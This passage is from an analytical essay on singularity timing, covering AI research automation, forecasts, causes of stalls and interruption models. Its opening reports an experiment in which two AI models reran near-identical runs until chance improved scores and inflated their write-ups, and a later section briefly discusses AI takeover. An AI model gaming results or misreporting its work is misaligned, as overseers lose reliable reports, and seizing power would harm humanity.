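An experiment by the research group Epoch AI covers more of the process. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. People had recently published such a method, which neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the gain from the human method, apparently by adapting older techniques. Claude Fable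 5 achieved almost nothing. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

The test compares AI with only one human invention, and it is hard to repeat because newer models have usually read about that invention. Even so, the newer models failed to match it, so they struggled partly with carrying out an idea, which more creativity alone would not have fixed. A model that could replace human researchers would need to come up with ideas, carry them out, and report honestly when something hadn't worked.

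### AI research inside the companies

AI companies use unreleased models and far more computing power than outsiders do, so public tests may understate what AI already contributes. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes their conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help.)

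In the 80,000 Hours podcast *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez, whose estimate of recovery times appeared earlier, describes METR's analysis of Anthropic's progress. METR plotted the test scores of all of Anthropic's models, including three that the public has not seen, and found that scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. New staff or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

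Outsiders have to take that share largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents at the company completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

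These numbers imply a horizon of about three hours on real work, far below METR's figure of 27 hours. This difference is central to Naam's criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are more than 30 times shorter than popular forecasts imply, and he expects the gap to widen.

Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, but his correction changes the projected date by years rather than generations. By October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. If that length started at three hours and doubled every seven months, it would reach a working year in 2032. Naam finds much slower growth when he requires an 80 percent success rate. If the length doubled only every two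 years, it would reach a working year around 2045, still about a decade before the earliest projected peak in world population.

He also doubts that AI will set off a runaway process. In the guest essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This roughly means that λθ is well below β in the equation for idea production. But AI could make up for missing researchers without a runaway process, and Naam still expects very rapid progress.

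People still fill the most important roles in AI research and development. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view at the end of November in its *Technical primer*, which describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people decide which ideas and results to pursue.

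### Economic growth has barely moved

None of this has yet had much effect on the economy. A singularity in the economists' sense would raise growth far above America's usual rate of about 2 percent a year, and that has not happened.

Ordinary economic growth, though, is only weak evidence about how soon AI could do research. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to measured output, and growth can lag far behind research if many tasks in the economy stay slow. But growth does affect funding for AI. Companies build larger models because investors expect large revenues, and if the revenues don't come, the investment will stop.

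### When forecasters expect AI to replace researchers

The newest forecasts give very short timelines. After METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would then rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

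Their simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on the same data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. The forecasters also admit that their main model did badly. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they now believe in. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward the date for fully automated programming by more than a year, and forecasts that change this quickly could also shift back to later dates.

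Mowshowitz's timeline in *Quickly, There's No Time* is slightly longer. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Respondents to older surveys gave much more probability to late dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament predicted when Nick Bostrom would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when a system will pass a set of demanding tests.

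| Who and when | What arrives | Median | Chance left after 2050 | Chance left after 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Not given | Not given |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Same | About 2028 | Not given | Not given |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | General AI | 2031 | Not given | Not given |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | Just under 50% | Not given |
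| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI, in Bostrom's judgment | Between 2050 and 2100 | 79% | 25% |

The two answers from AI researchers can hardly both be right. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, yet the median dates for the two are 69 years apart. The researchers evidently find it hard to imagine the last occupations disappearing, and the late dates they give for this partly reflect the wording of the question.

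The superforecasters' 25 percent should also carry less weight, because they answered before the release of ChatGPT and gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. The older answers still deserve some weight, because the newest forecasts come from people who have been among the most alarmed about AI for years, and those forecasts concentrate on what happens if present trends continue. To estimate the chance that AI still hasn't arrived by 2050 or 2100, it helps to consider what could break those trends.

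### What could stall AI

The delays below are rough judgements, and each assumes that AI was otherwise on course to replace researchers by the 2030s.

| Cause | Likely delay | What could make it last a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment stops growing | 5 to 30 years | AI lacks an essential idea while population falls |
| Too little electricity | 1 to 10 years | Hardly anything |
| War destroys Taiwan's chip factories | 5 to 15 years | Nuclear escalation |
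| Waiting periods between models | Under 3 years | Rules that keep getting stricter |
| Worldwide moratorium | 5 to 50 years | Permanent enforcement everywhere |

Spending on AI training will hit a limit soon. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the most expensive model today costs $2 billion to train, at that rate the cost would reach $1 trillion, nearly 1 percent of world output, in about seven years. Companies could not keep multiplying their spending for long after that.

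Electricity supply limits AI more in particular places than worldwide. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that their consumption would double by 2030. The usual problem is the wait for turbines, transformers and a grid connection. Companies can get around it by building their own power stations, moving to countries with spare capacity or spreading a training run over several sites. Both the wait and these alternatives take years rather than generations.

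Chips are more vulnerable because so few places can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. A Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply within weeks, and the factories might not survive the fighting.

Other countries could build on the chip industries they already have. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about four years from the start of construction to volume production. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can make chips that are nearly as advanced, and Chinese companies make somewhat older designs without ASML's best machines. The AI chips already in data centres would also keep working for years. Five to fifteen years is therefore a reasonable guess for the delay. A war that also destroyed industry in America, Europe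 and East Asia would be a global collapse, which the earlier risk estimates already include.

### Deliberate slowdowns

The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 would be short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let governments block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If ten such models lie between today's and one that can replace researchers, ten waits of 90 days would add about two and a half years. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic has already taken some steps toward what Amodei proposed on its own.

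A moratorium, which the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed, could last much longer. Many of its supporters want development to stop only until it is safe to continue. Christiano, for example, wants a pause until researchers are much better at making AI systems do what people intend and at protecting those systems from theft. Nobody knows how long that would take, because it depends on how hard these problems are.

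Enforcement would get harder every year. If the computing power available for a given price rises 1.4-fold a year, a forbidden training run becomes nearly 30 times cheaper in ten years and more than 800 times cheaper in twenty. Better methods would reduce the cost further. Few factories make the chips, so governments could restrict those as well, but they would have to keep doing so after the people who remembered the original danger had retired.

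Precedents for a long moratorium on AI are mixed. Biologists who stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed them under new rules within about two years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has held for more than fifty years, though several countries have built bombs outside it. A moratorium of several decades is therefore conceivable. One that lasts for centuries would need an authority more durable than most states in history, and rivals would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

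Researchers could still use existing AI models during a long moratorium, unless it banned those too. Today's agents complete nearly half of some short research tasks. If governments froze AI at that level, a shrinking population would still have more research capacity than Hanson or Jones assumed in their calculations.

### If the investment boom fails

A common argument, made by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness* (2024), is that AI will either arrive by the early 2030s or take a very long time. Recent progress has depended on huge yearly increases in computing power and in the number of researchers. Once those increases stop, progress slows sharply, so the chance that AI arrives in any given year falls.

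A rough calculation supports this but suggests a limit to the delay. Suppose the computing power behind the largest models grows fourfold a year, and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. After investment levels off, chips might improve 1.4-fold and methods 1.5-fold, for a total of 2.1-fold. Progress would be a little more than three times slower:

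log(12)/log(2.1) ≈ 3.3

If AI needed a thousand times more effective computing power than the boom had provided, getting there would take about 9 more years instead of 3. A millionfold shortfall would take about 19 years to close. A delay of a century would require a shortfall of a factor of about 10^32.

Earlier downturns in AI are consistent with a shorter delay. Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and late 1980s, and recovered within about a decade each time. A crash would also leave power stations, published methods and many thousands of trained people, just as the telecoms crash of 2001 left cables that companies later used for video and cloud computing.

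The calculation assumes that more computing power and better methods would eventually be enough. They might not be if AI lacks some essential ability that nobody knows how to provide. The best candidate at present is judgment about which experiments to run, which AI still does poorly. Progress would then depend on human researchers making a discovery of unknown difficulty, and the number of researchers might shrink every year after the 2050s. This combination is the most plausible way for AI to fail to prevent centuries of stagnation.

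### The chance that AI is still missing in 2050 or 2100

One way to estimate that chance is to assume an 80 to 90 percent probability that methods similar to today's can produce AI capable of replacing researchers. If so, suppose there is a 3 to 5 percent chance that such AI arrives after 2050 and a 1 percent chance that it arrives after 2100, mostly because of war or a moratorium. The remaining 10 to 20 percent is the probability that current methods lack something essential. In that case, the older surveys may be a fair guide, with about a 50 percent chance of arrival after 2050 and a 25 percent chance after 2100.

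Together these imply that, if no collapse comes first, the chance that AI will be unable to do research without people is about 8 to 14 percent in 2050 and 3 to 6 percent in 2100. The result depends mostly on the probability assigned to AI missing an ability. Someone who set that probability at 50 percent would get about 27 percent for 2050 and 13 percent for 2100.

### AI as a remedy for a shrinking population

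AI could offset a falling population without completely replacing researchers. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year for 50 years, about 61 percent would remain, and AI could make up the loss by making each about 1.65 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. If AI sped up every field that much, it would offset the 50-year decline.

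But that gain would have to keep growing. American research effort has had to double every 13 years to keep productivity rising at a steady pace, so a single 1.7-fold improvement would sustain growth for only about ten years. AI research is also unusually easy to speed up with AI because much of it is programming, whereas drug trials and fusion reactors have slower steps. Still, even if AI's task horizon doubled only every two years, it would reach a working year about a decade before the earliest projected peak in population, and Hanson's calculation allows another 28 to 62 years' worth of innovation after the peak.

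### AI as a cause of collapse

Some of the people who expect AI soonest also expect it to cause a disaster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board, as saying there is "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government falls. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects AI systems that emerge from rapid self-improvement to be able to develop new weapons and defeat humanity in a conflict. According to the magazine, most people who worry about these risks expect the danger later, in a few years.

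Only some of these disasters would delay a singularity. AI systems that took power from people would probably keep industry running, because they would need chips and electricity. Such a takeover could be terrible for humanity and still bring a singularity early.

AISI's primer warns that faster AI research could give people tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons before companies and governments can test for them or prepare defences. A group that released several engineered diseases at once could do far more damage than a natural pandemic. Competition over AI could also start a war, because a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to attack that rival's data centres or chip factories first. An AI system might also do great damage while trying to seize power, then fail to keep industry going.

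Dependence on AI is a slower danger. If AI ran power grids, factories and deliveries for a generation, few people might know how to run them by hand. A fault shared by every copy of the same model could then stop many systems at once. The hidden common supplier in the Japanese car industry posed the same kind of risk on a much smaller scale. Several companies now make leading models, which provides some protection.

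The dangerous period for a delayed singularity runs from when AI can help cause a collapse to when AI can do research without people. In 2026, the experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid. That averages about 0.14 percent a year, or 0.7 percent if the dangerous period lasts five years. On the guess used earlier, at most 30 percent of such catastrophes would end industry worldwide, so the chance of that happening during the period is about 0.2 percent or less. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 5 percent, which is much closer to the views of the most alarmed researchers, the chance would be between 1 and 7 percent, many times the risk from every other cause over the same five years.

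A pause would reduce this danger but expose the world to all the others for longer. At the rates estimated earlier, twenty more years without advanced AI would add 0.1 to 2 percentage points to the chance of a global collapse. The 2026 experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 2 percent instead of 10 if progress is slow. If a pause achieved the same reduction, and 5 to 30 percent of those catastrophes would have ended industry, it would lower the chance of collapse by 0.4 to 2.4 points. A pause would therefore change the chance of a centuries-long delay very little in either direction, but it could lower the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by several points.

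## How a possible interruption changes the expected date

A 1 percent chance of a 500-year delay makes the average date of a singularity five years later but hardly changes the most likely date. A simple model with round numbers, which is not a published forecast, illustrates how far apart the two dates can be.

Let s be the chance per year of a singularity while technology is still advancing, c the chance per year that an interruption begins, and R the length of an interruption in years. Suppose that no singularity can happen during an interruption, and that research afterwards resumes where it stopped, with s and c unchanged. Forecasts of AI are evidence about s, forecasts of catastrophe and population about c, and estimates of recovery time about R.

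Sooner or later either a singularity or an interruption happens. Since their yearly chances are s and c, the chance that the singularity comes first is

s/(s + c)

To find the average wait, call it T. The first event comes after 1/(s + c) years on average. With probability c/(s + c) it is an interruption, and then R years pass before the whole wait starts again. So

T = 1/(s + c) + (c/(s + c)) × (R + T)

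and solving for T gives

T = (1 + cR)/s

On average, a singularity takes 1/s years of progress, and each year of progress adds cR years of interruption.

### Two examples

In the examples below, every interruption lasts 500 years. The first has a 3 percent yearly chance of a singularity and a 0.3 percent yearly chance of an interruption. In the second, both chances are 0.5 percent.

| | s = 3%, c = 0.3% | s = 0.5%, c = 0.5% |
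| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the singularity comes first | 91% | 50% |
| Median wait without interruptions | 23 years | 139 years |
| Median wait with interruptions | 24 years | 516 years |
| Mean wait without interruptions | 33 years | 200 years |
| Mean wait with interruptions | 83 years | 700 years |
| Singularity within 100 years | 88% | 32% |
| Between 100 and 500 years | 3% | 18% |
| Between 500 and 1,000 years | 8% | 24% |
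| Later | 1% | 26% |

Both examples are more pessimistic than the evidence in earlier sections supports. An interruption risk of 0.3 percent a year is about three times the top of the range for global collapse, though it also includes stagnation. Even the 3 percent annual chance of a singularity puts the median around 2050, much later than recent AI forecasts.

In the first example, interruptions move the median by only a year but more than double the mean. The chance of a singularity by year t with no interruption before it is

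s/(s + c) × (1 − e^(−(s + c)t))

which reaches one half after 24 years. In the second example this chance approaches one half but never gets there. The median therefore has to wait until some histories have come out of their first interruption, just after year 500.

When the singularity and an interruption are about equally likely to come first, a small change in the interruption risk can shift the median by centuries. If the risk in the second example were 0.4 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the median would fall from 516 years to 256. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so the median is unreliable in such cases.

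### Why the dates form clusters

The possible dates in the first example fall into two main clusters. In 91 percent of histories, the singularity arrives without an interruption, after about 30 years on average. In another 8 percent, exactly one interruption comes first, and the average is about 560 years. The remaining histories have two or more interruptions. Between the clusters, from year 150 to year 500, the singularity has only a 0.6 percent chance of arriving.

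The mean of 83 years lies between the two cluster averages and is typical of neither cluster. Reporting only the mean would give 2110 as the expected year, although the model puts the chance of an earlier singularity at 85 percent. If the singularity hasn't happened by 2110, the most likely reason is that an interruption has begun, in which case it is still centuries away. A more useful forecast would give a 91 percent chance that the singularity happens without an interruption, with a median of 21 years in that case, and a 9 percent chance that it takes more than 500 years.

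Real interruptions would vary in length, so the second cluster would be a long, low hump, but the mean wait depends only on their average length. If nine in ten lasted 200 years and one in ten lasted 3,200, the average would still be 500 years and the mean wait still 83, but most delayed singularities would come three centuries sooner than if every interruption lasted 500 years.

### What a long wait would show

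We have so far treated s as known, but nobody knows whether the remaining steps to a singularity are easy or hard. Each year without a singularity is some evidence that they are hard.

Suppose there are two possibilities. In a fast world the yearly chance of a singularity is 5 percent, and in a slow world it is 0.2 percent. Someone starts out 80 percent confident of living in the fast world. The chance of getting through 40 years without a singularity is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, in the fast world, and e^(−0.08), or 92.3 percent, in the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the slow world is then

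(0.2 × 0.923)/(0.2 × 0.923 + 0.8 × 0.135) ≈ 63%

The table adds an interruption risk of 0.3 percent a year in both worlds and assumes that no interruption has begun yet.

| Years without a singularity | Probability of the slow world | Average yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it still comes before an interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 4.0% | 83% |
| 20 | 40% | 3.1% | 73% |
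| 40 | 63% | 2.0% | 60% |
| 60 | 82% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 80 | 92% | 0.6% | 44% |

In this example, a long wait lowers the odds only because it is evidence about which world people have been in all along. After 80 years without a singularity, the average remaining wait is far longer than it seemed at the start, so someone who keeps predicting one "in about 20 years" is ignoring that evidence.

The update is justified only if the fast hypothesis predicted a singularity in the years that passed. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised to see one before 2005, so the first twelve years without one were no evidence against his forecast. Years spent in an interruption don't count either, because both hypotheses predict no singularity then. People could also learn from AI's progress. Forty years in which AI steadily took over more research would look very different from forty years in which it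 got stuck, even if neither produced a singularity.

### Extinction during an interruption

The model so far assumes that humanity always recovers. Let q be the chance that an interruption ends in extinction, and P the chance that humanity ever reaches a singularity. Either the singularity comes first, or an interruption does and humanity has to survive it and try again:

P = s/(s + c) + (c/(s + c)) × (1 − q) × P

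Solving for P gives

P = s/(s + cq)

If a tenth of interruptions end in extinction, P is 99 percent in the first example and 91 percent in the second. If half do, P falls to 95 percent and 67 percent. Extinction also shortens the average wait among the histories that reach a singularity, because most histories with many interruptions end in extinction first. In the second example, when half of interruptions end in extinction (q is one half), that wait is 300 years instead of 700.

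Extinction is probably more likely during some kinds of interruption than others. A farming society that has lost its weapons along with its industry mainly faces natural dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, which adds up to less than 0.06 percent over 500 years. People would be in much more danger during the collapse and in the first years afterwards, when few might be left.

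Stagnation is different because industrial society keeps its nuclear weapons and laboratories. Today's technology includes several ways to destroy civilization and few good defences against them, so a civilization that stayed at this level for millennia would face the same risk repeatedly. This is one of MacAskill's main reasons for worrying about stagnation. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future*, compares it to "buying a lot of lottery tickets for world destruction."

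The risk of extinction during stagnation depends on how long the stagnation lasts, and using the average length can again mislead. Suppose the extinction hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and take MacAskill's example of a 90 percent chance that stagnation lasts two centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The overall chance of extinction is then 26 percent, because extinction is almost certain in the longer case but humanity has about a four in five chance of surviving the shorter one. Using only the average length of 1,180 years would give 69 percent.

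In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the forecaster Eli Lifland disputed MacAskill's numbers. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 5 percent, compared with MacAskill's 35 percent, and its expected length at 600 years, with less than a 2 percent chance of ten thousand years or more. A group of five forecasters, including Lifland, also estimated a 5 percent chance of stagnation. With the same 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction, MacAskill's 35 percent and his example lengths give about a 9 percent chance that humanity stagnates and then dies out, while Lifland's figures give at most about 2 percent.

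Much of the gap came from AI, since Lifland gave an 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. But he also thought MacAskill underestimated what countries would try if growth stopped. Human cloning and genetic enhancement are mostly held back by taboos, and some countries would probably turn to them because any country that succeeded could become a world power.

### Whether collapse could repeat forever

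A civilization that collapses and recovers may collapse again. Bostrom argues that this can't plausibly go on forever, because the cause would have to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that knew about it and tried to prevent it, without ever killing everyone. If the cause depended on bad luck or on mistakes that people could learn from, some civilization would eventually avoid collapse. He concludes that endless cycles would need "a carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism" that keeps civilization within a narrow range of development.

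The timing model leads to the same conclusion. After each recovery, the chance that humanity survives another interruption before any singularity is c(1 − q)/(s + c). In the second example, with no extinction, this chance is one half, so the chance of ten interruptions in a row is about one in a thousand. The cycle is certain to continue only if s and q are both exactly zero.

A very long series of interruptions is much more likely than an endless one. If the yearly chance of a singularity were only 0.01 percent and the yearly risk of an interruption were 0.5 percent, there would be a 14 percent chance of at least 100 interruptions before the singularity, which would take about 70,000 years. Bostrom accepts that humanity might go through such cycles for many millennia.

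His argument also requires that the chance of escape not dwindle. If the chance is 10 percent in the first cycle, 5 percent in the second, and keeps halving, then 81 percent of histories never include an escape. The chance could fall in roughly this way if each civilization used up resources that the next one needed, such as easily mined coal. Even then, the cycle would eventually end, because natural hazards would wipe out a species that stayed on one planet.

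Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, each lasting 1,000 years. In one, called Ouroboros, civilization repeatedly collapses without any outside shock. It starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. After 70 dormant years it gets back 35 percent of the original stock, enough for another 215 years.

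This looks like the mechanism Bostrom considers implausible, but the simulation doesn't show that it could exist. Technology in the model never reduces the rate at which a society uses resources, so no society can escape the mechanism by learning. Blanco and colleagues say they chose the recovery values to fit each story rather than basing them on observation.

Blanco and colleagues' results are still useful for seeing how interruptions add up. Across their ten futures, a civilization is active for between 38 and 100 percent of the time. In the timing model, the long-run active share before any singularity is 1/(1 + cR), and the mean wait is 1/s divided by that share. A civilization active 38 percent of the time would therefore take about 2.6 times as long on average to reach a singularity as one that never stopped. The share falls to 38 percent even with recovery delays of no more than a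 century, because the least active society runs out of resources again only 24 years after each recovery.

### Growth and the risk of standing still

The idea that a stalled civilization stays exposed to its own weapons has a more general form. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the hazard rate of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, depends only on the level of technology. The chance that humanity survives indefinitely is

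e^(−X)

where X is the sum of the hazard over all future years. If technology stops forever at a level with any risk at all, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if it eventually reaches technology that makes the hazard fall towards zero fast enough.

On these assumptions, faster progress is safer in the long run, even if it leads to more dangerous technology at first. Suppose it takes a century to get through a dangerous stage of technological development, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and that the next stage is safe. The chance of surviving the dangerous stage is 90 percent. Doubling the speed of progress raises that chance to 95 percent, while a 500-year stall partway through lowers it to 55 percent.

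A collapse wouldn't avoid the danger either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then, but survivors who rebuilt would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other hazards of the past century again. A collapse could therefore be fairly safe while it lasted and still reduce humanity's chances of survival.

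The basic model doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that richer societies will pay more for safety. They let a society give up part of its potential consumption to reduce the hazard, which is proportional to

A^α x^β

Here A is the most that people could consume with their technology, and x is the fraction they actually consume. (These exponents are unrelated to the α and β used for research.) If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology while x stays the same doubles the hazard. Cutting x by 29 percent cancels that increase and still leaves people consuming 41 percent more than before. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they may cut x further and lower the hazard. The hazard first rises and then falls, as pollution has in some countries that grew rich. A stagnant society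 doesn't gain the extra wealth that might lead people to reduce the hazard in this way.

This depends on governments acting sensibly and on people caring enough about safety as they get richer. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that few people have defended the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that today's high risk is temporary. If the hazard never falls, humanity will eventually die out with or without an interruption, though stagnation at a low hazard would delay this.

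A critic in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* made a related objection to an earlier version of the argument. If risk is still low today and about to climb steeply, rushing towards its peak looks less attractive. In the basic model, a temporary stall before the peak doesn't help, because humanity has to cross it anyway. But people who care mostly about the next century could reasonably prefer to wait, and so could anyone who expected to use the time to lower the peak.

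The conclusion is also weaker if the danger comes from developing technology, as with an experiment that might create a new plague, instead of from having it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the same experiments faster leaves the total risk unchanged. Stopping forever would avoid the remaining experiments, but an interruption would only postpone them. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, provided some risky technology, such as nuclear weapons, already exists.

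### Hazards that change over time

The timing model assumes that the chance of an interruption is the same every year, which fits nuclear war better than population decline, which works more like a deadline. If an interruption were certain to begin in exactly 60 years, a singularity with a yearly chance of 3 percent would still come first 83 percent of the time, but one with a yearly chance of 0.5 percent would do so only 26 percent of the time. With a deadline like Hanson's, the average speed of progress matters less than how much progress happens before it. An AI boom in the 2030s would prevent the pause, but the same boom in the 2090s might come too late.

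Shocks could also hit a society that is still rebuilding. As an extreme case, suppose the interruption risk c continues during recovery and every new shock sends the survivors back to the beginning. The average recovery then takes

(e^(cR) − 1)/c

years instead of R, and the mean wait for a singularity becomes e^(cR)/s. In the first example it rises from 83 years to 149, and in the second from 700 to about 2,400. Lifland considered repeated catastrophes the most plausible way for stagnation to last a very long time. The formula overstates the problem for a society without modern weapons, but it might fit the last stage of rebuilding, when those weapons returned.

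### When AI brings both closer

So far we have assumed that a higher chance of a singularity doesn't change the risk of an interruption. But AI could also help cause a collapse, so the two probabilities may rise together.

Suppose the risk of an interruption from causes unrelated to AI is 0.1 percent a year, and AI adds a risk equal to one twentieth of the yearly chance of a singularity. If that yearly chance is 3 percent, the singularity comes before an interruption 92 percent of the time. Raising it tenfold, to 30 percent, increases this only to 95 percent. A faster arrival leaves less time for the background risk, but the yearly risk from AI also grows tenfold and now makes up most of the total. Without the risk from AI, the same speed-up would have raised the probability from 97 to 99.7 percent.

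Economists disagree about how AI and catastrophe are linked. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, where the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount to the yearly hazard, so faster growth makes the world dangerous sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe nearly the opposite, a rich society that buys safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on how much the firms already have.

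*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates two sources of catastrophic risk from AI: running systems at a given level of ability, and moving quickly to the next level. A pause immediately stops the second, while the first continues but falls as safety research progresses. The paper's baseline assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down, split equally between the two sources. It also assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 percent of what it would have been. If that year came before the dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39 percent, not counting any risk during the pause itself.

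These are assumed values, and 75 percent is far above most forecasts. The distinction still matters for a delayed singularity because an interruption would rarely bring the benefits of a deliberate pause. In a stagnant or collapsed world, safety research would stop too, so people would face the same dangers when progress resumed.

### A rebuilt society may behave differently

The model also assumes that progress is as fast after an interruption as before it. Surviving knowledge could speed up later progress. If the yearly chance of a singularity in the second example rose from 0.5 to 2 percent after the first interruption, the mean wait would fall from 700 years to about 440. But a smaller population and scarcer fuel could slow progress. If the chance fell to 0.1 percent instead, the mean wait would rise to 2,100 years.

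People might also not want to continue developing technology, because they blamed it for the collapse or because, after generations of stagnation, they no longer saw the point of research. In *Will MacAskill*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about his book, MacAskill gives a reason to doubt that this would last. If only one of thousands of societies is growing, that society eventually becomes the whole economy. He thinks inventions before the Industrial Revolution could easily have come centuries or even thousands of years earlier or later, but that the incentives to grow were strong enough for industry to come eventually.

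His argument works only if the societies are different. If 100 independent societies each have a 1 percent chance per century of resuming progress, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does so within a century. If the whole world shares one culture, the chance is 1 percent and the average wait is 10,000 years. MacAskill worried that a single global culture, especially under a world government, might turn against science and stay that way. Lifland gave less than a 5 percent chance that the world would become so uniform and remain so for millennia, partly because a stagnant world would lack the technology to enforce uniformity. A global collapse would make uniformity even harder to maintain, since it would cut the survivors off from one another.
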